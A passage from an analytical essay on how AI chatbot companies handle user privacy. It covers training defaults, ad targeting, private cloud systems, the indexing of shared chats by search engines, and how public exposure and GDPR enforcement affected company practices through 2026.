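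Under the terms in force in February 2026, the switch applied to the free plan and the paid Pro and Max plans. Turning it off stopped Anthropic from using new chats in future training, but didn't affect models already trained or training already under way. Anthropic could still improve its safety filters using chats they had flagged. If a user reopened an old conversation, the current setting applied to it.

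This is some evidence against the commercial view, because Anthropic gave up a safeguard that no law required and some customers valued. One explanation is that the safeguard had not won it many consumers. Christakis cites figures from January 2026 in which ChatGPT had 64.5% of worldwide visits to chatbot websites, Gemini 21.5% and Claude 2.0%. These figures come from after the change and leave out apps, but they make it unlikely that the old policy had attracted a mass audience. Gemini had more than ten times Claude's traffic, even though Gemini's users had to give up their chat history to avoid training.

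The change doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's reputation either. Anthropic still ranked above OpenAI for trust in Zou's survey nine months later. But most respondents didn't know their assistant's training policy, so many Claude users may not have noticed the weaker default and so would not have left over it.

### Ads in ChatGPT and voice recordings from Echo speakers

When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it turned ad personalisation on by default. It seems to have worried about trust, since it kept chats from advertisers and left ads out of its more expensive plans. But if a subscriber pays for Plus to avoid ads, OpenAI still trains on their chats by default, as it does on the free plan.

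In March 2025, Amazon withdrew an option on some Echo speakers called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which turned speech into text on the speaker and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon said Alexa's new generative AI features depended on processing in its cloud. Users could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but they then had to rely on Amazon to delete audio that the old option would have kept in their homes.

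Amazon told reporters that fewer than 0.03% of its customers had used the option. That figure is a poor measure of demand, because the option worked only on three Echo models, in English and in the United States, and users had to find it and turn it on. If a company hides a safeguard in a menu, it can expect few people to use it, and can then cite low use as a reason to remove it.

### Google's two changes in November 2026

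Google loosened one privacy rule and tightened another in the same announcement. Before the announcement, Gemini's Keep Activity setting controlled both chat history and training. For *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), anoni.net checked Google's help pages on 8 November and found that the setting was on by default for adults on both free and paid plans.

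Paying customers had complained about this. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes what its writer, a Pro subscriber, lost by turning the setting off after seeing the warning. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, another subscriber asked why Google forced this choice on people when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not.

On 16 November, Google announced separate settings for history and training, which would arrive worldwide over the following weeks (Aubard, 2026, *Vos conversations Gemini ne doivent plus forcément servir à entraîner l’IA*).

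News reports disagree about Gemini's new default settings for saving history and training AI models. McNeal reported that both would be off by default, which would make Gemini the first large chatbot to return to opt-in training. Сизов reported that both would start off only for people who had already turned Keep Activity off. For everyone else, history would stay on, and they could decide separately about training. HelenTech's *Google、Gemini アプリで履歴の保存と AI モデルの学習への利用を個別に設定可能に。今後数週間で展開* also reported that the settings would be off for people who had turned Keep Activity off.

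The narrower account is more likely, because two reports agree that each user's earlier choice carries over. But neither report gives the initial training setting for people who had left Keep Activity on. They are probably the majority, since most people don't change defaults. If training stays on for them, Google has added a better way to opt out but kept the old default.

The same announcement lengthened storage for temporary chats and chats with history off. The effect on users depends on what they had chosen before:

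| What the user wants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| History, and doesn't mind training | Available | No change |
| History without training | Not available | Available |
| No history and no training | Google keeps chats for 72 hours | Google keeps chats for about two months |

The people in the last row had already given up their history for the sake of privacy, and they now get less of it.

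According to Dellinger, Google said the longer period would help make Gemini safer as AI systems become more capable. That is a better argument for exceeding three days than for going to 60, since OpenAI and Anthropic normally use 30 days.

No law is known to have required Google's separate training setting, and competition probably contributed to it. Three rivals already offered the choice, and Google's customers were pointing this out. In March, Christakis had also made separating the two settings the first of ten recommendations. The issue received some public attention too, including a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News that began on 4 November, less than two weeks before the announcement, but Google had probably started building the new controls before then. This is one of the better cases for the commercial view, although the new setting came with a change that reduced privacy.

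Google is adding similar controls to other products while expanding its use of the data. According to BGR's *Google Is Using Your Search Data To Train AI*, Google wants to train AI on material from other products with Gemini features, including photos and videos that people share to get help. Bonggolto (2026), in *You can soon block Google's AI from training on your Search history*, reported that users would soon have a switch to prevent training on their Search history.

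Companies are also using more data for advertising. In October, Sattelberg (2026) reported in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* that Google would do this for people who turn on Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on their other Google services. In 2017, Google had stopped scanning Gmail to personalise ads. Users have to turn the feature on first, but they may do so because they want a more helpful assistant, without realising that it also affects their ads.

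### Why three companies built servers they cannot read

Apple, Google and Meta have each spent heavily on cloud systems meant to keep their own staff from reading users' requests. No law required this design, and companies could comply with general privacy laws without it, since rivals ran chatbots on ordinary servers in the same countries. It is harder to tell whether Apple, Google and Meta acted under public or legal pressure.

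When Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, users had been suing it for almost five years over Siri recordings that contractors had listened to. The lawsuit concerned accidental recordings by an older product, so it was not quite pressure over the same practice. Apple would still have been aware of the legal risk of letting people hear what users say to an assistant.

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It must have started building the system well before that September, when a US jury ordered it to pay about $425 million for collecting data from people who had switched off a tracking setting, so the verdict can't be why Google built it. The case was also about activity in apps, not AI requests.

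Meta described Private Processing in spring 2025, while preparing to add AI features to WhatsApp. That summer, contractors told Business Insider that they routinely saw identifying details in people's conversations with Meta's chatbot. King and colleagues recount that reporters identified at least one user from the material. In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which prevents this kind of reading. By then, the practice had been public for about nine months, and the technology behind Incognito Chat had existed for longer.

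| Safeguard | Pressure at the time | Likely classification | Data the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, 2024 | Lawsuit over Siri recordings | Unforced | Little, since Apple doesn't train its main models on users' requests |
| Google Private AI Compute, 2025 | Verdict over app tracking | Unforced | Little, since Magic Cue had worked on the phone |
| Meta Private Processing for WhatsApp messages, 2025 | None known over the same practice | Unforced | None, since Meta couldn't read the messages before |
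| Meta Incognito Chat, 2026 | Reports about contractors reading chats | Uncertain | Some, if people use it instead of ordinary Meta AI chats |

The first three cases are good evidence that companies adopt strong safeguards voluntarily, but each company gave up little or no data it had been using. WhatsApp is the clearest example. Its messages were already end-to-end encrypted, so Meta could not have summarised them on an ordinary server without breaking the promise it uses to sell the app. It had to build a sealed system, run the feature on phones or do without it. The sealed system let Meta offer AI where it would otherwise have struggled to.

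Apple was in a similar position because it had spent years advertising that it kept personal data on the iPhone, and the models it wanted to use were too large for a phone. Sending requests to servers where its staff could read them would have weakened one of the iPhone's main selling points. Google used its sealed system for features on Pixel phones but kept ordinary servers for the Gemini app, where it collects far more conversation data.

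Meta's decisions about Instagram suggest that its motives vary by product. It reportedly ended end-to-end encrypted messages on Instagram only days before it announced Incognito Chat, and gave low use as the reason. Users had to turn that encryption on themselves, so this argument has the same weakness as Amazon's. Removing private messaging from one app and extending it in another in the same month would be odd if Meta had concluded that it was good for business in general. It makes more sense if privacy is central to how Meta sells WhatsApp but not to how it sells Instagram.

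Incognito Chat is the hardest case to explain by a lack of useful data, because Meta trains on ordinary chats with its chatbot and uses them to target ads. Meta loses useful data each time a user goes incognito, but making the mode optional limits that loss. In the earlier invented example, the company rejected a safeguard that cost $5 per user and gained it only $2. Suppose the company instead offers the safeguard as an option and 10% of people use it. If the cost is proportional to use, it averages 10% × $5 = $0.50 per user. If the option is enough to keep the 2% who would have left, the company still gains $2 per user, so it adopts the safeguard.

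The same reasoning applies to temporary chats and settings that let users opt out of training. People who care a lot about privacy can find them, while the provider keeps collecting data from everyone else. Commercial interest may therefore lead companies to build good private modes but never to make privacy the default.

A few smaller companies make privacy the default. King and colleagues mention Proton, which keeps no logs of chats, and Tinfoil, which runs models in secure hardware that users can verify. Neither depends on advertising, and both would have little to sell without these safeguards. They show that such products are possible, but their customers are a small and unusually cautious part of the market.

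### Better terms for business customers

King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude business customers' data from training. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on an organisation's data unless the organisation explicitly agrees. Consumers usually have to ask for their data to be excluded. The researchers call this a two-tiered system and recommend that lawmakers require the same opt-in rule for consumers.

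Payment alone doesn't explain why the group described as "paying customers" gets better protection. OpenAI and Anthropic train by default on chats from ChatGPT Plus and Pro and Claude Pro and Max subscribers, who also pay.

Bargaining power is a better explanation. Suppose training on one user's data is worth $5 to a provider. A company with 2,000 employees would pay $300 a year for each of them, but its lawyers refuse to sign unless the provider rules out training. The provider will agree, because it would rather give up $10,000 than lose a $600,000 contract. Now suppose the provider has 2,000 separate consumers worth $100 each, and 2% of them would leave over the same issue. It would lose only $4,000 by ignoring them, so it keeps the data. The consumers may dislike training just as much as the company does, but most haven't read the terms, and nobody negotiates for them as a group.

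Businesses also insist on privacy for reasons that don't apply to individuals. They have trade secrets to protect, and a law firm or hospital has duties to its clients or patients. In some places, the law also restricts what a supplier may do with data it handles for a customer. So bargaining doesn't fully explain the gap between business and consumer protections, and the gap doesn't show how much privacy ordinary users would demand if they were equally well informed.

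Anthropic built competitive models for more than two years while leaving consumer chats out of training by default, which shows that a provider can run a successful chatbot without training on its users' chats. Excluding everyone's chats may still lower the quality of models, including for business customers. That loss may have grown since then as companies have come to rely more on training with real tasks, but providers don't publish figures that would let outsiders estimate it.

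Business terms protect the organisation that signs the contract, which may not be the person using the product. In June 2026, Google announced in *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026) that administrators of business accounts could decide whether employees may use temporary chats or delete their Gemini conversations. An employee who asks about headaches on a work account may therefore have the question kept out of model training but be unable to delete it from a system their employer controls.

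## What public exposure changes

A company that is free to use people's data may still back down when the public finds out how it does so. A journalist or security researcher may expose the practice, or users may notice it themselves. In the five best-known cases, no regulator is known to have ordered the company to change before it acted. The table shows the number of days from the first wide coverage to the first corrective step.

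| Case | What became public | Days | What changed | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Siri, 2019 | Contractors listened to recordings | 7 | Apple keeps audio only if users opt in | No known reversal, but Apple still keeps transcripts |
| Zoom, 2023 | Terms broad enough to allow AI training on calls | 1 for a partial promise, 5 for a full one | Zoom ruled out such training | No known reversal |
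| Microsoft Recall, 2024 | Screenshots on by default and easy to steal | Under 7 | Off by default, encrypted | Still opt-in, security still disputed |
| Meta AI app, 2025 | Personal chats in a public feed | About 7 | A warning, then a feed of videos instead | Users can post only AI videos |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Shared chats in Google results | About 2 | OpenAI removed the search option | Still removed |

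### How the five companies backed down

In July 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could tick a box to let search engines find it. Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* reports that a Google search for part of the address used in shared links turned up nearly 4,500 conversations, some about addiction, abuse or mental illness. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, puts the full number at almost 100,000.

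OpenAI had asked for consent, but many people evidently hadn't understood what they were agreeing to. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief as saying the option gave people "too many opportunities" to share things by accident. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the company does not intend search engines to list shared pages. But anyone who has a link shared from a personal account can still open it, and the user can't restrict it to certain people or set an expiry date.

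The Meta AI app launched in April 2025 with a public feed called Discover. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reported that some users seemed to think the Share button saved their chats privately. One user added "keep this private" to posts that were already public, according to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*. People logged in with their Instagram or Facebook accounts, so a 404 Media reporter could easily identify nearly all of them, according to *Meta invents new way to humiliate users with feed of people’s chats*.

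Meta did not respond to an early warning in Fast Company. After the posts went viral in June, the company added a warning that appeared when users tapped Share. Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, said in July that a mandatory warning screen had been in place only briefly.

In September Meta announced Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos. *Meta Launches Short-Form AI-Generated Video Feed* (Gánem, 2025) reports that it would replace Discover. That ended the posting of chats, but Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) presented the new feed as a creative tool. The lasting fix may therefore have come more from a change of product than from the complaints.

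Microsoft announced Recall, its searchable record of a PC's screen, in May 2024. The feature takes a screenshot every few seconds, and Microsoft planned to turn it on by default. Researchers then showed how malware could steal the data, and SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default* reported that same week that the feature would be off by default. Microsoft also promised, in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, to encrypt the search index and to require users to prove their presence before viewing screenshots.

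Microsoft soon withdrew Recall from the launch and released a redesigned version in April 2025. It remained opt-in a year later, but GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) reported that researchers still disputed its safety. According to a timeline by the blogger Voss, a new tool read Recall data from a Windows process in March 2026, and a Microsoft executive replied that this was "not a bypass". The exposure changed the default but did not settle whether the stored data was secure.

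In March 2023, Zoom changed its terms to claim a "perpetual, worldwide" licence to use customers' content, as ISACA's *Lessons learned from a controversial terms of service update* recounts. The clause drew little attention until Sunday 6 August, when the website Stack Diary reported that it allowed AI training. The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback* (2023) describes an executive answering angry users on Hacker News that night.

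On Monday, Zoom said it did not train on calls "without customer consent", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The statement did not make clear whether a meeting's host could consent for everyone else. By Friday, Zoom (2023) had ruled out using customers' audio, video or chats to train its own or anyone else's AI models. Zoom told Full Fact that it had never done so (*Can Zoom use your meetings to train AI?*). If that is true, public exposure removed a permission but did not change what Zoom did with calls.

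Apple suspended human review of Siri recordings one week after the Guardian revealed it (Harding, 2019, *Apple and Google Suspend Listening to Audio Recorded by Virtual Assistants*). Later that month, Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) announced permanent changes. The company would keep audio only from people who opted in, and employees would review it instead of contractors. But Apple would still store computer-generated transcripts (Consumer Reports, *Apple Suspends Listening to Recordings of Siri Users*), and its February 2026 policy still allowed this.

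### The same mistake at six chatbot companies

These five cases are famous partly because the companies backed down. Cases can also be chosen by defect. At least six companies have let search engines list conversations that users shared from their chatbots, and the outcomes are much less encouraging.

| Chatbot | When exposed | Response | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | September 2023 | Google removed the chats from search | No known recurrence |
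| ChatGPT | July 2025 | OpenAI removed the option in about two days | No known recurrence |
| Meta AI | Summer 2025 | Meta still allowed indexing in August | Chats no longer appear in the feed, status of shared links unclear |
| Grok | August 2025 | No immediate reply to reporters | xAI reportedly deleted the sharing feature |
| Claude | September 2025 | The results disappeared from Google | Chats appeared in Google again in July 2026 |
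| Amazon's Nova | 2025 | None known | Unknown |

The first was Bard, whose share pages lacked the instruction that tells search engines not to list them (Willison, 2023). The mistake was public almost two years before the ChatGPT reports, but other companies later made similar ones.

*Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, more than the first count for ChatGPT. Users got no warning that search engines might list what they shared. Three weeks earlier, Elon Musk had used OpenAI's embarrassment to promote Grok. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* reported that xAI later deleted the sharing feature.

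The Grok case also shows that response times depend on when the count begins. Forbes (2025) found that users of X had been warning about the indexing since January, seven months before the press coverage. Reporters also usually ask a company for comment before they publish, so a reversal within two days of a story may have begun before the story ran.

Claude's case shows that a fix can fail. Martin (2025) reported in *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* that the transcripts had disappeared from the search results, but ten months later Reddit users found shared Claude chats in Google again. According to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (2026), TechCrunch found medical material and files with the names and phone numbers of primary school children.

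Search Engine Journal checked Anthropic's settings on 27 July and found that one instruction to Google was blocking another. The robots.txt file told Google's crawler (the program that collects web pages) not to open the chat pages, while a "noindex" instruction sent with those pages told Google not to list them. Because the crawler didn't open the pages, it couldn't read "noindex", so Google could still list their addresses if it found links to them elsewhere. It is unclear whether "noindex" was already there when Google first listed the chats.

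The Claude chats had disappeared from search results by 27 July, but many of the links still worked. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that people could still find artifacts, the documents and small apps that users make with Claude. Anthropic replied that its links could not be guessed and that search engines found them only after someone posted them publicly. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, summarized this position as "it's not their problem."

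According to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, every shared chat page now carries a "noindex" instruction, which tells search engines not to list the page. The instruction works only if search engines' crawlers are allowed to open the page, which the help page doesn't address. Anthropic also can't control copies on other websites, and Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* noted that people had already archived and circulated some of the chats.

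The evidence about Amazon is one sentence in the policy comparison by King and colleagues. They found that the company posted shared Nova chats for search indexing after removing the user's name. Removing the name doesn't make a chat anonymous. Amazon has made no known public response.

Only Google and OpenAI are known to have fixed the problem promptly without it recurring. The evidence on Meta, xAI and Amazon is too limited to conclude that they failed to do so, but exposing one company did not prompt the others to check their own products.

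### Whether the defect has to be visible

One explanation is that exposure works better on defects people can see for themselves than on hidden ones. Anyone could scroll through Meta's feed or search Google for shared chats and prove the problem with a screenshot, but people outside a company can't see how long it actually keeps a conversation.

The speed of the responses doesn't fit this explanation well. Siri users couldn't see the contractors, and hardly any Zoom customers had noticed the clause. Once news reports made these practices visible, though, both companies acted within a week, about as fast as Meta did.

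The changes companies made fit the explanation better. Apple stopped keeping audio by default but still kept transcripts, although a transcript can reveal the same illness or family dispute. A voice recording probably makes a more disturbing news story than a transcript does. Meta likewise added Incognito Chat after the 2025 reports about its contractors but continued to use ordinary chats. The press covered Google's longer retention period in November 2026, and as of early December Google was not known to have reversed it.

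The low cost of these changes to the companies explains the same pattern at least as well as visibility does. OpenAI gave up an experiment, Zoom gave up a right it said it had never used, and Microsoft kept Recall as an option. Apple gave up more, since recordings help improve speech recognition, but it could still use transcripts and audio from volunteers. None of these concessions threatened a main source of income. Training on chats by default is worth more to a provider, and years of criticism have not ended it. Separating the two explanations would require a hidden practice that cost little to stop and a visible one that earned a lot. Zoom's clause was hidden and cost little to drop, so its quick removal favours cost.

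### Whether companies are afraid of the law

A second explanation, which the Siri case supports, is that companies give way because they expect lawsuits or new laws. Google paused human reviews in Europe on 1 August 2019 after a German regulator's order, and Apple announced its suspension the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amid scrutiny, Apple freezes human reviews of Siri conversations* (2019). Apple was under no such order but could see that one might follow. The effect of the Guardian's report is hard to separate from that of the order to Google.

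Zoom also had legal reasons to be careful. It had been under an FTC order since 2021 over earlier claims about its encryption, so another misleading statement could have been expensive. King and colleagues cite a 2019 study for the claim that companies typically improve the design of their privacy policies only after a regulator or lawsuit forces them to. That claim is about the policies themselves, and a company can make its policy clearer without changing how it uses data.

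OpenAI and xAI make a useful comparison because both offered chatbots in the United States and Europe and had similar defects within weeks of each other. xAI arguably faced more legal risk, because it had given users no warning, while OpenAI had asked them to tick a box. Yet OpenAI acted in about two days, and xAI did not immediately answer reporters. If companies responded only to legal risk, xAI should have acted faster. OpenAI may have cared more about its reputation with ordinary users, or xAI may have thought enforcement unlikely.

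Recall also fits the legal explanation poorly. It stored screenshots on the user's own PC and did not send them to Microsoft, so the objections were mostly about security. Microsoft was about to launch a line of computers with Recall as a prominent feature. A poor reception would have hurt sales immediately, whereas a lawsuit might have taken years. Commercial interest seems a better explanation, though no known figures show how many buyers Microsoft would have lost.

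This kind of commercial pressure works only after a product has upset people. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said that technology companies try things out on the public and "see if somebody complains", according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*. If so, the first users suffer the harm that reveals a defect, and fixing it later can't retrieve what strangers have already copied.

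### The exposures nobody remembers

People remember exposures better when the company backs down. The reversal produces a second round of news stories and gives the case a clear ending. If the company says nothing, reporters often have no reason to return to the subject.

Suppose there are 100 exposures and companies change their practice after 30 of them. If people remember 80% of those 30 cases but only 20% of the other 70, they remember 24 successes and 14 failures. Exposure then seems to work 63% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. In general,

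remembered odds of success = true odds × (chance of remembering a success ÷ chance of remembering a failure).

In this example, the true odds of success are 30 to 70, but successes are four times as likely to be remembered, so the remembered odds are 120 to 70. Nobody knows the real ratio for privacy cases, so the five reversals in the first table show that exposure can work but not how often.

Incident databases reduce this problem if they record cases before anyone knows the outcome, as the OECD did with its entry *Meta AI App's Public Feed Exposes Users' Sensitive Data* (2025). But a case still has to attract attention to be recorded, and a sentence about Amazon's shared chats in an academic paper attracts much less than Meta's public feed full of embarrassing questions.

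The comparison between visible and hidden defects also has a selection problem. A hidden practice becomes public only if someone leaks it, finds it in a document or detects it with technical tools. The Siri story was unusually powerful because it had a whistleblower and recordings of private moments. Most practices that outsiders never discover can't be counted, so the quick responses by Apple and Zoom probably make exposure look more effective against hidden practices than it is.

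## What privacy law changes

Publicity seldom ends a practice that earns a provider a lot of money, such as choosing ads based on what people tell a chatbot. Whether law does better is easiest to judge when one company runs the same product under different rules at the same time, as Meta has done since December 2025.

### One chatbot under different laws

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they saw on its other apps. Someone who chatted about hiking might then see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and certain other subjects to show ads. It planned the change for "most regions".

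Meta excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from its plan to target ads using people's conversations with its AI chatbot, according to The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot* (2025). Hersey and Figueiredo (2025) reported that these regions were excluded only "initially" and that Meta would offer no opt-out anywhere else (*Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*).

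Meta gave no reason for the exceptions in its announcement, but privacy law is the most likely one. South Korea's regulator had fined Meta in 2024 for using information about people's religion and sexual orientation in advertising. In 2025 Meta settled a British lawsuit by agreeing to stop showing the claimant targeted ads. Brazil also has a privacy law similar to the GDPR but was not among the reported exceptions, so having such a law doesn't seem to have been enough by itself.

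In the EU, a competition law complicates the comparison. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data, and the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under it in April 2025. Meta then agreed to offer EU users less personalised ads on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). The Act doesn't apply in the UK or South Korea, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

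The gap seems to have lasted, though the evidence is limited. *Meta AI Chats & Ads Update* (2026), a June summary by the marketing firm NuTech Digital, lists the same three exceptions, and Meta is not known to have ended them since. According to Android Authority's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, Meta also announced in June that it would personalise its chatbot with people's activity on other companies' websites, starting in the United States and several other countries.

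OpenAI treats Europeans differently too. It brought ads to ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, to the UK in June and to 31 more European countries in late August (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). In an email, OpenAI told users in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland that their ads would at first depend on the topic of the current chat, their general location and their type of device, but not on past chats or memories (PPC Land, *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads*, 2026). OpenAI would ask them to opt in before it personalised their ads, whereas Americans had personalisation on by default.

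Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, found that OpenAI's revised European privacy policy gives consent as the legal basis for personalised ads and "legitimate interest" as the basis for other ads. Under the GDPR, legitimate interest lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people. In late October, OpenAI still listed personalised ads as unavailable in the EEA and Switzerland.

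Other gaps between Europe and the United States have closed. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) describes how LinkedIn began training AI on Europeans' profiles and public posts in 2025, after doing the same in the United States.

| Practice | United States | Europe | Gap in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI chats used for ads | Since December 2025, no opt-out | EU and UK left out | Not known to have closed |
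| Any ads in ChatGPT | Since February 2026 | UK since June, EEA and Switzerland since late August | Closed |
| ChatGPT ads based on past chats | On by default | Not offered in the EEA or Switzerland | Still open in October |
| LinkedIn data used to train AI | In effect before 2025's expansion | Added in 2025, with an opt-out | Mostly closed |

European law delayed the ads and LinkedIn's training by months but did not stop them. Its more lasting effect is on detailed advertising profiles, for which regulators would probably require consent. Law can also give some users a control that others lack. When Meta began training on EU users' chats with Meta AI in 2025, it gave them a form to object, while King and colleagues found no clear way for Americans to opt out.

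When deciding where to make exceptions, companies probably consider what each regulator is likely to do as well as the wording of the law. British law still follows the GDPR closely, yet Meta's exception for AI chats mentions the UK and OpenAI's exception for personalised ads doesn't.

Before Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK in November 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told the company that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. This is close to the third view's ideal of a promise backed by law. However, the ICO did not specify in its statement what Meta has to report, so outsiders can't yet tell whether Meta is keeping the promise.

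### Italy's order and the fine that followed

A second way to test the effect of privacy law is to compare a product before and after a regulator's order. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended the service there. On 11 April, the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to get the ban lifted (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine*, 2026).

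ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data in training, given Europeans a form for objecting to that use, and added an age check for Italian users. On 25 April it had also given users worldwide a setting that turned off chat history and kept new chats out of training. In this first version, users could not keep new chats out of training and still save their history, a restriction Gemini also had until November 2026.

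OpenAI almost certainly added the age check and the explanation because of the Italian order, since the Garante had asked for both. It is less clear whether the order led to the worldwide setting. OpenAI's chief technology officer told Reuters that the setting came from months of work, not from the ban. The order may have sped up its release, but no regulator had required it outside Italy.

The ban also had drawbacks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also used tools for bypassing internet blocks more, so some of them probably kept using ChatGPT without any of the new protections.

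The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante also ordered a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media.

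A court in Rome annulled the whole decision against OpenAI by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, including its EUR 15 million fine, on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. The court ruled that the case should have moved to Ireland, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EEA answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that office is for its cross-border business. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main European office in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision.

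Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". This is an overstatement, since Italy also announced a €5 million fine in 2025 against Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika. But in OpenAI's case, the temporary ban led the company to change its product within a month, while the fine took more than a year and a half and was overturned on its first appeal.

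### What studies of the GDPR found

Statistical studies cover many more companies than these cases do, but most are about websites, apps and ordinary businesses from before ChatGPT existed.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that the GDPR reduced European firms' data storage by 26% and their computing by 15%, compared with similar American firms. The estimates come from a large cloud company's records. They subtract the change among American firms after the GDPR took effect in 2018 from the change among European firms, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes growth that both groups had in common.

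The 26% reduction is relative to how much data European firms would have stored if their storage had grown at the same rate as American firms' storage, so they could still have stored more than before. For example, if American firms' storage doubled over the period and European firms' storage grew by 48%, the Europeans would have 1.48 ÷ 2 = 0.74 times as much data as expected.

This is some of the best evidence that a privacy law can make companies keep less data. But the records don't separate personal data from other kinds, and the largest AI companies are unlike the typical firm that rents cloud storage. Demirer and colleagues also estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20%. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, used the same figure in 2025 to criticise the law, according to PPC Land.

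The GDPR seems to have done more harm in the app market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concludes that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. In the paper's model of the market, the law also reduced the value people got from apps by about a third.

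These estimates are less certain than those for storage. Google's app store is global, so the researchers had no large group of apps that the GDPR clearly did not affect to use for comparison, and they relied heavily on the timing of the changes. Other causes, such as Google's own removal of low-quality apps, are hard to rule out. The estimate of lost value also leaves out any benefit from better privacy. If some of the lost apps made their money by selling data, removing them was part of the law's purpose.

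Research on website tracking suggests a more modest effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology companies soon after the GDPR took effect. The market for these companies' services also became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share. By the end of 2018, the number of outside companies that the websites used had returned to its earlier level.

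*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2025) covers 294 publishers. Tracking grew both at publishers subject to the GDPR and in the comparison group, but publishers subject to the law ended up with about 15% fewer trackers than they would have had if they had followed the comparison group's trend. The reduction was largest for trackers that collected and shared personal data, while the GDPR had little effect on advertising trackers. The law may therefore have slowed the growth of tracking even where before-and-after counts show no lasting change.

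*Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2022) found no significant drop in how much content European sites produced. The GDPR's costs therefore seem to vary widely between markets. Its benefits are harder to measure, because nobody can observe the leaks and misuse that would have happened to data a company never stored.

### Why companies may comply only on paper

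Many companies responded to the GDPR with consent requests that were hard to refuse. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements the researchers took from European law. In a small experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the share of people who consented by more than 20 percentage points.

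A regulator can read a policy or a pop-up in minutes, but tracing a conversation through a provider's systems takes engineers and the company's cooperation. Companies therefore have a reason to perfect their documents before their systems. Article 25 of the GDPR requires effective measures but lets companies choose them, which makes it easier for companies to argue that what they already do is enough.

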